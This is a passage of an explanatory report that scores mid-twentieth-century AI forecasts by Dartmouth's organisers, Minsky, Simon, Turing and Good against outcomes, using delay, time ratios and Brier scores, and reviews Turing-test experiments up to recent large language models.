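# Predictions about AI from the 1950s to the 2000s, Scored Against Outcomes

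## The forecasters and how an old forecast is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a text or diagnosing an illness. Between 1950 and the 2000s, researchers, governments and companies predicted when AI would reach a long list of achievements. The largest was human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do about everything a person's mind can do. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many of these forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts the height of the excitement between 1956 and 1973. A second wave followed in the early 1980s, but he thinks it had more to do with commercial programs for narrow tasks than with human-level AI.

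### The people and their two approaches

Alan Turing, a British mathematician, asked in 1950 whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation, a test now named after him. John McCarthy, also a mathematician, helped organise the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, whose proposal brought the term "artificial intelligence" into use. Marvin Minsky, another of the organisers, had a background in mathematics and neurology and later helped found the AI laboratory at MIT. Herbert Simon, a social scientist in Pittsburgh, and Allen Newell, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank, worked together on one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the perceptron, a machine that learned to tell simple patterns apart.

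Simon, Newell, McCarthy and (for most of his career) Minsky worked on symbolic AI, meaning programs that reason by applying written rules to symbols. A symbolic chess program stores the position as a list of pieces and squares, works out the legal moves from rules that a programmer typed in, and compares them using further rules. Rosenblatt's perceptron was an early neural network, a program of simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from examples. To learn the letter A, the network gets many pictures of letters, and a procedure adjusts the connections after each mistake, so nobody has to write down what the letter looks like.

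Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth organisers, made a similar distinction in 1963, in an article that Muehlhauser quotes at length. He distinguished a logical approach (a procedure guaranteed to solve every problem of a given class) from a heuristic one and a neurological one. He expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells over the same period unless neurophysiology had a breakthrough. Most of the early forecasters also expected progress to come from rule-based programs, often without stating this in their forecasts.

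### Four kinds of prediction

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) count as a prediction anything that narrows down what to expect of the future, not just dates, and sort predictions into four kinds.

Timelines and outcome predictions give a time for a particular achievement, such as Turing's expectation that a machine would pass his test by 2000. Scenarios are conditional. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that if somebody builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow. Plans are conditional on somebody's effort. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed in 2008 that anyone who scans a human brain and simulates the scan on a computer will get an AI. The last kind, "issues and metastatements", covers claims about obstacles and impossibility, such as the physicist David Deutsch's view that AI requires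 a new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

Sorting predictions by type matters because each type fails differently. A timeline fails when its year passes without the event. Nobody can test a scenario until its condition comes true, or a plan until somebody carries it out. A single counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) classes the Dartmouth proposal as a plan and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on AI as a statement about obstacles, so neither has a simple due date to check.

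### From a quotation to a dated claim

Scoring a forecast takes seven steps: finding the original wording, splitting it into single claims, specifying the event with its due date and conditions, dating the outcome, computing the error, combining the result with others, and explaining it.

The original wording of a forecast can be hard to establish. Muehlhauser often found that secondary sources disagreed with the originals, and Minsky denied having made one of the most quoted forecasts attributed to him. People also misremember themselves as having been right, so Armstrong and colleagues hold forecasters to their words at the time and set aside later justifications.

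A single passage may contain many claims. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described whole decades at once. *Assessing Kurzweil*, an exercise with volunteer assessors, split the book's predictions into 172 statements. Without the split, a critic or admirer could judge a whole passage by a single false or true claim. But the 172 statements are not independent tests, since one mistake, such as a wrong estimate of the growth of computer power, would make many of them wrong.

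A forecast can also be vague about the event itself. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A program that does well only on IQ tests might count, or one that beats people at chess, or neither. Sometimes the vagueness doesn't matter because every reasonable reading leads to the same score. Where the readings lead to different scores, the honest course is to score each one or leave the forecast unscored.

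To score a philosophical argument, one has to extract a testable claim from it. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can match the mind, because every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has a true sentence that it cannot prove. Armstrong and Sotala extract the weaker, testable claim that self-reference will cause trouble for the builders of advanced AI. They also warn that scorers may be tempted to make opponents' claims stronger than they were and allies' claims weaker.

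Due dates need conventions too. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each forecast of human-level AI to one year. They used the midpoint of a range, rounded down, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% likelihood, they used that year. Some forecasters gave dates only for AI less or more capable than a human. Armstrong and Sotala left those dates uncorrected because there were few of them and the two kinds were about equally common. Phrases like "during this century" still required judgement, since they could mean either a range or a deadline.

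In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that it came within the next hundred years. That gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989, with a central estimate of 1979. Read strictly, the forecast is void if nobody builds such a brain by 2059, and wrong if somebody builds the first one after 1989 but before then.

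The best precedent for establishing when a predicted outcome occurred comes from outside AI. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more from 16 old reports on subjects such as technology, population and energy. She and her colleagues looked for two independent sources for each outcome, accepted one where a single body was the authority on the data, and had a senior analyst check the finding. They could verify 435 forecasts, and rated 41% of those as needing a moderate amount of interpretation or a lot. Some of the difficulty was in deciding what threshold a forecast had set. In Mullins's example, flying cars existed by 2010 but were not commonplace, so the score depends on which of the two was forecast.

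### Computing the error

With three years in hand (when the forecaster spoke, when the event was due, when it happened) the arithmetic is short.

Horizon = due date − year of the forecast

Delay = year of the event − due date

Time ratio = (year of the event − year of the forecast) ÷ horizon = 1 + delay ÷ horizon

The delay is in years, and a negative delay means that the event came early. The time ratio has no unit. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact, and a ratio above 1 means the event came late. For example, if a forecaster predicted in 1960 that a machine would do some task by 1975, and a machine first did it in 1990, the horizon is 15 years and the delay is 15 years. The ratio is 30 ÷ 15 = 2.0, which means the task took twice as long as the forecaster allowed.

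If no machine had done it by 2026, the forecast would be unresolved. The delay would be at least 51 years and the ratio at least 66 ÷ 15 = 4.4, and both minimums would rise every year.

| Invented forecast | Event | Horizon | Delay | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 1960 for 1975 | 1990 | 15 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Made in 1960 for 1965 | 1972 | 5 | 7 | 2.4 |
| Made in 1960 for 1975 | none by 2026 | 15 | at least 51 | at least 4.4 |
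| Made in 2000 for 2020 | none by 2026 | 20 | at least 6 | at least 1.3 |

The first two rows show why one measure is not enough. The forecast for 1965 is better by delay, at 7 years late against 15, but worse by ratio, because its delay was longer in proportion to its five-year horizon than the other's was to its fifteen-year horizon. A ministry that had budgeted for the machine would care about the delay. The ratio is better for judging how badly forecasters underestimate difficulty, but when the horizon is short, an error of a year or two in dating the event changes it a lot.

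Minimum ratios for unresolved forecasts of different ages are weak evidence of who was the better forecaster. The minimum of 1.3 in the last row is much lower than 4.4, but that forecast is only 26 years old and has not had time to reach a higher ratio.

Mullins also measures this delay, which she calls signed temporal forecast error, and uses its absolute size as a second measure. She counts a forecast as a success if the event falls within 30% of the horizon on either side of the due date, or a time ratio between 0.7 and 1.3 in this report's terms. The invented 1960 forecast was due in 1975, so the event would have had to happen within 4.5 years of that date, and 1990 is well outside that range.

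Negative forecasts are scored with the same arithmetic, but with the verdict reversed. A 1965 forecast that no machine will do a task before 1985 is right if a machine first does it in 1985 or later, and wrong by nine years if one does it in 1976. A forecast of "never" has no due date, so there is no ratio to compute. One can only record whether the event has happened and how long the claim lasted.

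### Pooling the errors and explaining them

One miss may be bad luck, so it helps to assess many forecasts together. Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI and found that the dates varied widely and that experts' dates were hard to distinguish from non-experts'. An ordinary average of the ratios of actual to forecast time can mislead. If one event takes half the forecast time and another takes double, the ratios are 0.5 and 2.0, which average 1.25 even though the two errors are proportionally equal. The median is safer, and it can still be calculated when some forecasts are unresolved, as long as they are fewer than half and each one's minimum ratio is already above the median. Leaving out the unresolved forecasts would remove the largest misses from the record.

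Some scorers have asked people to judge forecasts instead of comparing predicted dates with actual ones. Open Philanthropy describes a study in which a researcher named Albright had eight experts grade 100 forecasts on a scale from "Bingo" down to "What?", and counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was the second highest or better. This method can be used on vaguely worded forecasts, but it doesn't measure the size of the error, and knowing how things turned out may influence how the experts read a forecast.

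The explanations of forecasting errors are the weakest part of this research. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two, the forecasting method and the horizon, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Mullins, who scored only forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, found no difference between longer and shorter horizons. She did find that 48% of forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded, against 16% of those from expert opinion. But nearly all of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the 16% may reflect that report as much as experts in general. Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, also doubts the random guesses used as its baseline, and without a fair baseline, a high success rate may only mean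 that the questions were easy.

### Forecasts that state a probability

Delay and ratio treat a forecast as a flat statement. A forecaster who gives a probability deserves a different score, and the usual one comes from the weather service. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed to take each possible outcome, subtract 1 from its forecast probability if it happened and 0 if it did not, square the difference, and add up. The average over all *n* forecasts is the score:

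P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here fᵢⱼ is the probability of outcome *j* in forecast *i*, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. Many later writers count only one of the two outcomes of a yes-or-no question, which halves the numbers. Suppose someone gave an 80% chance that a machine would do a task by 1975, and it did not. The score is 0.8² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.5, and a 100% forecast would have scored 2.

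In Brier's own example, ten forecasts of rain or no rain score 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored a worse 0.42. Forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they actually believe, because claiming more certainty than they have worsens their score on average.

One can also test whether probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. They could tell wetter days from drier ones but were far too confident.

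That test doesn't work on most old forecasts about AI, because the forecasters gave a date but no probability. Muehlhauser points out that someone whose forecasts came true half the time was well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each, but badly calibrated if they were 90% sure. A scorer could assume that each forecaster gave the event a 50% chance of happening by the stated date. If the forecasters were well calibrated, about half the events should then have happened on time. The scorer can check this, but the 50% is the scorer's own assumption. Treating the same dates as certainties would give every forecast that missed its date the maximum penalty of 2.

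A percentage in a forecast may not be the probability that the forecast will come true. Turing's 30% for the year 2000 was a pass rate in the test, and he gave no probability that machines would reach it. Good came closer to giving one in 1965, when he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far beyond any person in every intellectual activity, was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. That puts his probability above 50% and his Brier score above 0.5, but one forecast is too few to measure his calibration, which would take dozens.

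## Establishing what was said at Dartmouth and by Minsky and Simon

Three famous cases show how much a forecast's score depends on its original wording and context. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop put an undated conjecture next to a dated plan. Minsky denied making the boldest forecast attributed to him. If a scorer dates Simon's forecast about work from a reprint, its deadline falls five years later.

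### The Dartmouth proposal and the summer of 1956

McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, IBM's manager of information research, suggested in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) that ten people study the subject for two months in the summer of 1956.

The Dartmouth proposal started from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe learning and all other aspects of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate them. The conjecture has no deadline, so nobody can calculate how late it is. It also claims more than that machines will become intelligent, because it says people could describe intelligence precisely. A neural network that learns a skill from examples may simulate that skill without anyone having described it precisely, and such a success would leave the claim about description open.

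A few lines later, the proposers gave a time frame. They thought "a significant advance" was possible on "one or more of these problems" if a carefully selected group worked on them together for a summer. The problems were the four aims listed in the proposal's previous sentence: to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves.

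The proposers listed seven topics for study. The first was better programs for existing computers, because they thought poor programming held the field back more than slow machines or small memories. The others were programming a computer to use language, arranging simulated neurons so that they formed concepts, measuring how much calculation a problem takes, self-improvement, forming abstractions from sensory data, and the role of randomness in creative thought. They did not promise to finish any of these, and a critic who says they promised a thinking machine by September 1956 is confusing their conjecture with their plan.

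The Rockefeller Foundation paid for about half of what McCarthy requested. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he asked for $13,500 for two months and the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks. Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, told McCarthy in November 1955 that the new field was hard to grasp clearly and justified only "a modest gamble". McCarthy later remembered asking for $15,000, and Hertog, writing in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, gives $14,000. The archive's figure is the safest because the archive holds the foundation's correspondence.

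Sources disagree about how long the meeting lasted. The Archive Center calls it a five-week gathering, which matches the grant. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* draws on attendees' notes, which put it at about eight weeks, from roughly 18 June to 17 August.

Those notes also show that the group carried out little of its plan. In May McCarthy had told the foundation to expect six people for the whole period, but two of them never came. Only he, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, who was interested in how machines could learn by induction, stayed throughout. Daily sessions drew between three and about eight people. McCarthy had said that the group would concentrate on programming a computer to form concepts and generalisations, but on 7 August, ten days before the end, he was still asking the others about chess as a possible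 joint project. Minsky was "very much against chess", others were lukewarm, and no group project followed. Solomonoff noted afterwards that the summer "wasn't very suggestive", although he had met some interesting people and written a report.

McCarthy's recollection in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) matches the notes. He wrote that there was "no real joint work" and no report on the summer, and that people already working on AI mostly continued as before.

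The plan can therefore be scored in two ways. It was conditional on a selected group working together for a summer, which did not happen, so on a strict reading nobody tested it. If the gathering was close enough to the plan to count, the question is whether there was a significant advance by the end of summer 1956. The best candidate is the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw that proved theorems, a problem then reserved for people. But the three had been working on it for many months, and the organisers had invited Newell and Simon for only two weeks, so they would very probably have finished it without the workshop.

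The clearest advance to grow out of the meeting was a geometry theorem prover, which Rochester's colleague Herbert Gelernter had working by 1959. Minsky had suggested geometry as a subject in which a program could use a diagram to guide its reasoning, and Rochester took up the idea. If the prover counts as the advance, the horizon was one year, the delay was three years and the time ratio was 4.0, though the short horizon inflates that ratio. The strict reading, that the plan remains untested, fits the facts better than either alternative.

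Armstrong and colleagues judge the proposal more harshly, though they find it careful and well organised and think it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available in 1955. Its writers had often built a simple model of a complicated problem and got a working machine or a useful insight from it, and intelligence looked like another such problem. Computers already did calculations that only very able people could do, and nobody yet had reason to suspect that understanding English would be much harder for them.

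There were reasons for doubt even then, since the early successes might have been the easy part. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the predictions were "very wrong", because all the tasks proved much harder than the proposers had claimed and remained unfinished in 2014. This is a fair criticism of the proposal's confidence and of the assumption that a concept people understand informally will be easy to formalise. But the sentence that gave a date promised only an advance on one problem, so the unfinished tasks don't show that it was wrong.

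McCarthy gave different explanations at different times for why the workshop fell short. In 1987 he said that the money had arrived in December, when most people had already made summer plans, and that with hindsight he would have waited until 1957. He called the direct scientific result "meager", though perhaps no more so than that of many conferences, and credited the workshop with giving the field its name. At a conference in 2006, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, he said that the workshop had not met his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Both explanations may be true, but the second suggests that he had privately hoped for more than the proposal promised. Dartmouth (2026), announcing a conference for the seventieth anniversary, credits the workshop with launching the field, but the proposers had not forecast that, so it does not count as a successful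 prediction.

### Minsky's forecasts of 1961 and 1967

In 1961 Minsky said he was very optimistic and added that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 and died in 2016, so the horizon was 55 years if "our lifetime" meant only his own. "Our" could also include younger people, some of whom are still alive. The word "may" makes the sentence harder to score than the uncertain date does, because no outcome could prove it wrong, and ignoring the word would change Minsky's claim.

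He was equally relaxed about dates at a panel discussion that year. He offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly, and eventually handwriting too. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

By 1967 Minsky was predicting much more. He was "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". "Few", "substantially" and "generation" are all open to interpretation. If a generation is 25 years, the forecast fell due in 1992, and if it is 30 years, in 1997. The forecast was wrong in either case, since in both years machines could still do only a scattering of narrow intellectual tasks. If the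 problem counts as unsolved in 2026, which some researchers would now dispute, the delay is at least 34 years on the shorter reading and at least 29 on the longer one.

### The 1970 article in *Life*

Three years later, *Life* magazine attributed a much bolder forecast to Minsky. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, reported that Minsky had recently told him that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. Darrach wrote that he had checked this with other researchers. Many thought the timetable somewhat wishful and asked for 15 years, but he reported that all of them agreed the machine would come.

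Minsky denied having said it. Two histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted report that Minsky protested when the article came out. One describes a long written rebuttal, but Muehlhauser did not find a copy. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up".

Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, complained more broadly that many of the article's direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". He also said his group had never demonstrated anything to Darrach, because it was changing computer systems throughout his visit. That would undermine the article's opening, an eyewitness account of the robot rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, inspecting one room after another, and finding a ramp that it uses to push a block off a platform. According to one of the histories, the real robot could barely manage a straight corridor.

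The article has plainer errors too. Darrach calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspells Shakey, the robot's name, as "Shaky" throughout. He also claims that the robot, suitably equipped, could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth, gathering rocks and deciding where to lay bridges over crevices.

A reporter who gets Turing's first name wrong may still quote someone accurately, so these errors prove little by themselves. Raphael's testimony is stronger evidence, although he too had reason to distance himself from an embarrassing article. Minsky's 1967 forecast is also evidence against the quotation, since he would have had to move his predicted date about twenty years earlier within three years. The rule against accepting forecasters' later justifications is meant for people who reinterpret their words, whereas Minsky disputed at the time that the words were his.

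Minsky's later account of what he had believed is weaker evidence. In the 1997 interview he said that he had shared the "realism" of McCarthy, who thought that hard work would produce an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years". The oldest version of this line that Muehlhauser found is from 1977, when McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take five to 500 years. The earliest article he found in which Minsky endorses the idea is from 1981. Both men may have thought this in 1970, but nothing from that year shows it. The forecast would also be nearly impossible to get wrong, since five to 500 years from 1977 covers 1982 to 2477.

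A scorer should therefore attribute the three-to-eight-year forecast to Darrach's article, and either leave it out of Minsky's record or mark it as disputed. The table shows how much this choice matters. It uses the later end of each range and treats the event as not having happened by 2026.

| Forecast | Due date | Delay | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky 1967, generation of 25 years | 1992 | at least 34 | at least 2.36 |
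| Minsky 1967, generation of 30 years | 1997 | at least 29 | at least 1.97 |
| *Life* 1970, attributed to Minsky | 1978 | at least 48 | at least 7.00 |
| *Life* 1970, attributed to other researchers | 1985 | at least 41 | at least 3.73 |

Accepting the *Life* quotation would roughly triple the ratio of Minsky's worst miss. The magazine printed "begin to educate itself", whereas Muehlhauser's transcription reads "be able to educate itself". The difference does not affect the score, but it shows that even a careful secondary source can alter a quotation.

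### Simon on machines and work

In 1960, three years after he and Newell had made a set of predictions for 1967, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". That prediction was due in 1980. The text was reprinted in 1965, and citing the reprint as the original moves the due date to 1985. The event had still not happened in 2026, so the prediction is at least 46 years late, and the ratio of elapsed to predicted time is at least 3.30. Using the reprint's date lowers these minimums to 41 years and 3.05, which makes the prediction look slightly more accurate. The error would matter far more if the event had happened in, say, 1983, because the reprint's date would then make a failed prediction look correct.

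The passage around the sentence matters more than the five years. Simon was discussing how people and machines would divide work, and he expected comparative advantage to decide it. Under this economic principle, each party should do what it is relatively best at, even if one party is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process ten invoices or dig two holes, while a person can process one invoice or dig one hole. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up five invoices for each hole it digs, while the person gives up only one, so the person should dig.

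Simon concluded that people would keep their greatest advantage in rough surroundings, such as when operating earth-moving equipment; in some kinds of problem solving that follow no set procedure; and in services that depend on meeting face to face. They would do less of an organisation's daily work and more maintenance of the system that did it.

Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was predicting human-level AI at all. But as the example of invoices and holes shows, people can keep a comparative advantage even when machines outdo them at everything, so the passage does not narrow the claim about what machines would be able to do. Simon himself separated the technical claim from the economic one, beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". Read literally, the technical claim is even broader than human-level AI, because "any work" includes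 manual labour, which a machine with a human mind and no hands could not do. On any reading, the prediction had not come true by 1980.

Simon forecast that people would still be working in 1980, and in which kinds of job, so the context rules out the popular inference that he expected machines to have taken everyone's job by then. His forecast about the kinds of job is hard to count as a success, though, because people would also have kept driving excavators and serving customers if machines had made no progress.

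## Forecasts that rested on computer power, from Turing to Kurzweil

Turing said how powerful a computer a thinking machine would need, whereas Minsky and Simon gave dates without specifying the computer power. Several later forecasters derived their dates from the growth of computer power. Forecasts based on computer power contain one claim about hardware and another about what people will make it do, and the two claims need separate scores.

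### Turing's game and his two estimates

Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Most later researchers have run a simpler version, in which a person and a machine both claim to be human.

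Turing's forecast comes later in the same paper and is easier to satisfy. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The machine would therefore need to win only three games in ten. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes and the 70% are part of this forecast, not of the test itself. The test compares the machine with the man, so a machine could fulfil the forecast and still fail the test.

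Turing gave a longer estimate in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion from January of that year. The mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed: "at least 100 years". The two estimates don't contradict each other, because the 1950 one allowed the machine to lose most of its games and the 1952 one concerned an open contest. Turing may also have become more cautious in the fifteen months between them. The 1950 forecast was due in 2000, and the 1952 forecast was that no machine would succeed before 2052.

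### Storage came early

If the 10⁹ means binary digits, the unit Turing used elsewhere in the paper, it is 125 megabytes. According to KubeDojo's *Chapter 10*, an online history of the game, Turing in 1947 put the brain's memory at about 10¹⁰ binary digits and that of the ACE, the computer he had designed, at about 200,000. On that reading, his forecast needed a store 5,000 times as large as the ACE's.

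Computers reached Turing's memory figure well before 2000. The Cray-2, a supercomputer of 1985, had about two gigabytes of main memory, 16 times that figure. By 2000 a new home computer typically had 64 or 128 megabytes of memory and a hard disk many times larger. Dating the event to the Cray-2 gives a delay of −15 years and a time ratio of 0.7. Dating it to an earlier machine would make the ratio lower.

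Turing would not have been surprised, because he expected programming to be the main difficulty. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. At that rate they would produce about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, roughly the machine's storage capacity. He also suggested a quicker way: building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then educating it.

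### The record of the game

Turing's forecast came due during the run of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest held from 1991 to 2019. Under the rules described in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), conversations lasted between 5 and 25 minutes depending on the year, the best program won a bronze medal, and a program that fooled half the judges in a three-player game would win a silver medal and $25,000. Nobody won the silver, but that doesn't settle Turing's forecast, which required only 30%. In the contest's early years, the organisers confined each conversation to a single topic, so a high score then would not have met his terms.

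In 2014 the organisers of an event marking sixty years since Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test after it fooled ten of its 30 judges. Temtsin and colleagues object that the organisers mistook Turing's prediction for his criterion for passing. This is a good reason not to say the chatbot passed, but 30% is still the right threshold for scoring the prediction.

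There are better reasons to doubt the result. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which let judges excuse its poor answers. The sample was also small. Fooling 10 of 30 judges is compatible with a true success rate of about 17% to 53%, so we can't conclude that the program exceeded Turing's 30% threshold.

Results changed quickly with large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. In 2023 about 1.5 million people played *Human or Not?*, an online game in which they chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a chatbot. They recognised the chatbots 60% of the time. That is within the 70% limit Turing forecast, but he allowed the interrogator five minutes.

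Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists, kept to Turing's five-minute limit. In their early studies, an interrogator talked to a single partner and decided whether it was human. *Who are you?* reports that, with the best of several prompts (the instructions a model receives before the conversation), interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In their follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the figure for GPT-4 was 54%. Both results exceed the 30% in Turing's forecast, but this format is easier for the machine than his. Interrogators have no real person to compare it with, so the machine passes whenever an interrogator tends to judge every partner human.

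Jones and Bergen removed that advantage in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), whose results they first released in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. Each interrogator questioned a person and a program at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Some of the programs were copies of ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, included to check that interrogators were paying attention. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

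GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when instructed to act like a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% with the same instructions. Without them, GPT-4.5 won 36% and LLaMa won 38%, while ELIZA won 23%. The undergraduates were harder to fool than the online workers, but they still judged GPT-4.5, rather than a fellow student, to be the human 69% of the time.

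ELIZA won 27% of its games among the online workers, three points short of Turing's 30% threshold. Some interrogators chose it as the human because it was sarcastic or rude and they didn't think an AI would be. People in 2000 had no such expectations of chatbots, so we can't infer from these scores how ELIZA would have done then. But a program can come close to 30% without being at all clever, which is another reason not to rely on Eugene Goostman's 33%.

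#### Objections about time and prompts

Temtsin and colleagues think that five-minute limits may explain the machines' successes. They ran 37 games with no time limit, with the interrogator and the human contestant in separate rooms, and 36 interrogators correctly identified the program, GPT-4-Turbo. They also ran 37 games of Turing's original version, in which a man imitates a woman, and the men fooled 21 interrogators. The machine fooled only one, so it failed badly by Turing's own criterion.

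Their experiment follows Turing's design more closely than any other, but it is a poor test of the later models. They chose GPT-4-Turbo partly because it was cheaper than GPT-4, and they prompted it to answer in formal language, whereas slang worked for GPT-4.5. They also found no significant effect of a game's length on whether the interrogator was right.

Other tests gave similar results. When Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with games of exactly 15 minutes, GPT-5 won 59% and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit. In May 2026 they ran 36 games in Finnish, lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They had expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse than models do in English. Seventeen final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three judges were too unsure to count. Even if all three had been right, the judges would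 have identified the machine only 56% of the time.

The Finnish judges went wrong partly because sixteen of them treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Of the 23 judgements they made on that basis, two were right. The experiment was small, and the researchers had told the model to match the length of the human's answers, which removed a possible clue.

The other objection is that the prompts are a trick, since researchers told the models to play characters whom people would excuse for not knowing much. Temtsin and colleagues compare the GPT-4 prompts, which described someone "pretty bad at math", with Eugene Goostman's persona as a boy. It would be inconsistent to disqualify Goostman for its persona and accept GPT-4.5, which also had one. Jones and Bergen answer that a program in a three-player game has to seem more human than the real person, so an excuse for its mistakes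 is not enough to win. They concede that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had also played a shy 19-year-old. That matters for whether the machine is intelligent, but Turing's forecast was about winning the game, and he expected programmers to decide how the machine should play.

#### The score

| Test that might count | Interrogators right | Delay | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
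| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | 67% | 14 | 1.28 |
| *Human or Not?*, 2023 (two minutes) | 60% | 23 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4, 2024 (one partner at a time) | 46% | 24 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4.5 with a persona, 2025 (three players) | 27% | 25 | 1.50 |

The 2025 experiment is the earliest to meet Turing's terms in full, with three players, five minutes, ordinary interrogators, free questioning and a sample large enough to trust. By that date, his forecast took 1.5 times as long to come true as he had allowed. Since he forecast only that programming such a machine would be possible, one could argue for using GPT-4's release in 2023 instead, but that lowers the ratio by just 0.04. Accepting Goostman would change the verdict, because its ratio of 1.28 is within the 30% margin that Mullins counts as a success, while the ratios for the later dates are not.

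The 1952 estimate is harder to score. If the 2025 games count as a contest with no questions barred, the machine arrived 27 years before Turing thought it could, so his forecast was too pessimistic. If the contest must include hours of questioning by experts, the forecast is still unresolved.

### I. J. Good's four dates

Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published a new estimate every few years. In 1959 he predicted a "really useful" artificial brain, with a central date of 1979, and thought it would design better machines and set off an explosion in science. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date of that explosion, and his cost estimate works out to about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. In 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not be built by the end of the century. By 1970, according to Muehlhauser, he expected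 it around 1994, give or take ten years.

| Year of forecast | Due date | Delay by 2026 | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1979 | at least 47 | at least 3.35 |
| 1962 | 1978 | at least 48 | at least 4.00 |
| 1965 | 2000 | at least 26 | at least 1.74 |
| 1970 | 1994 | at least 32 | at least 2.33 |

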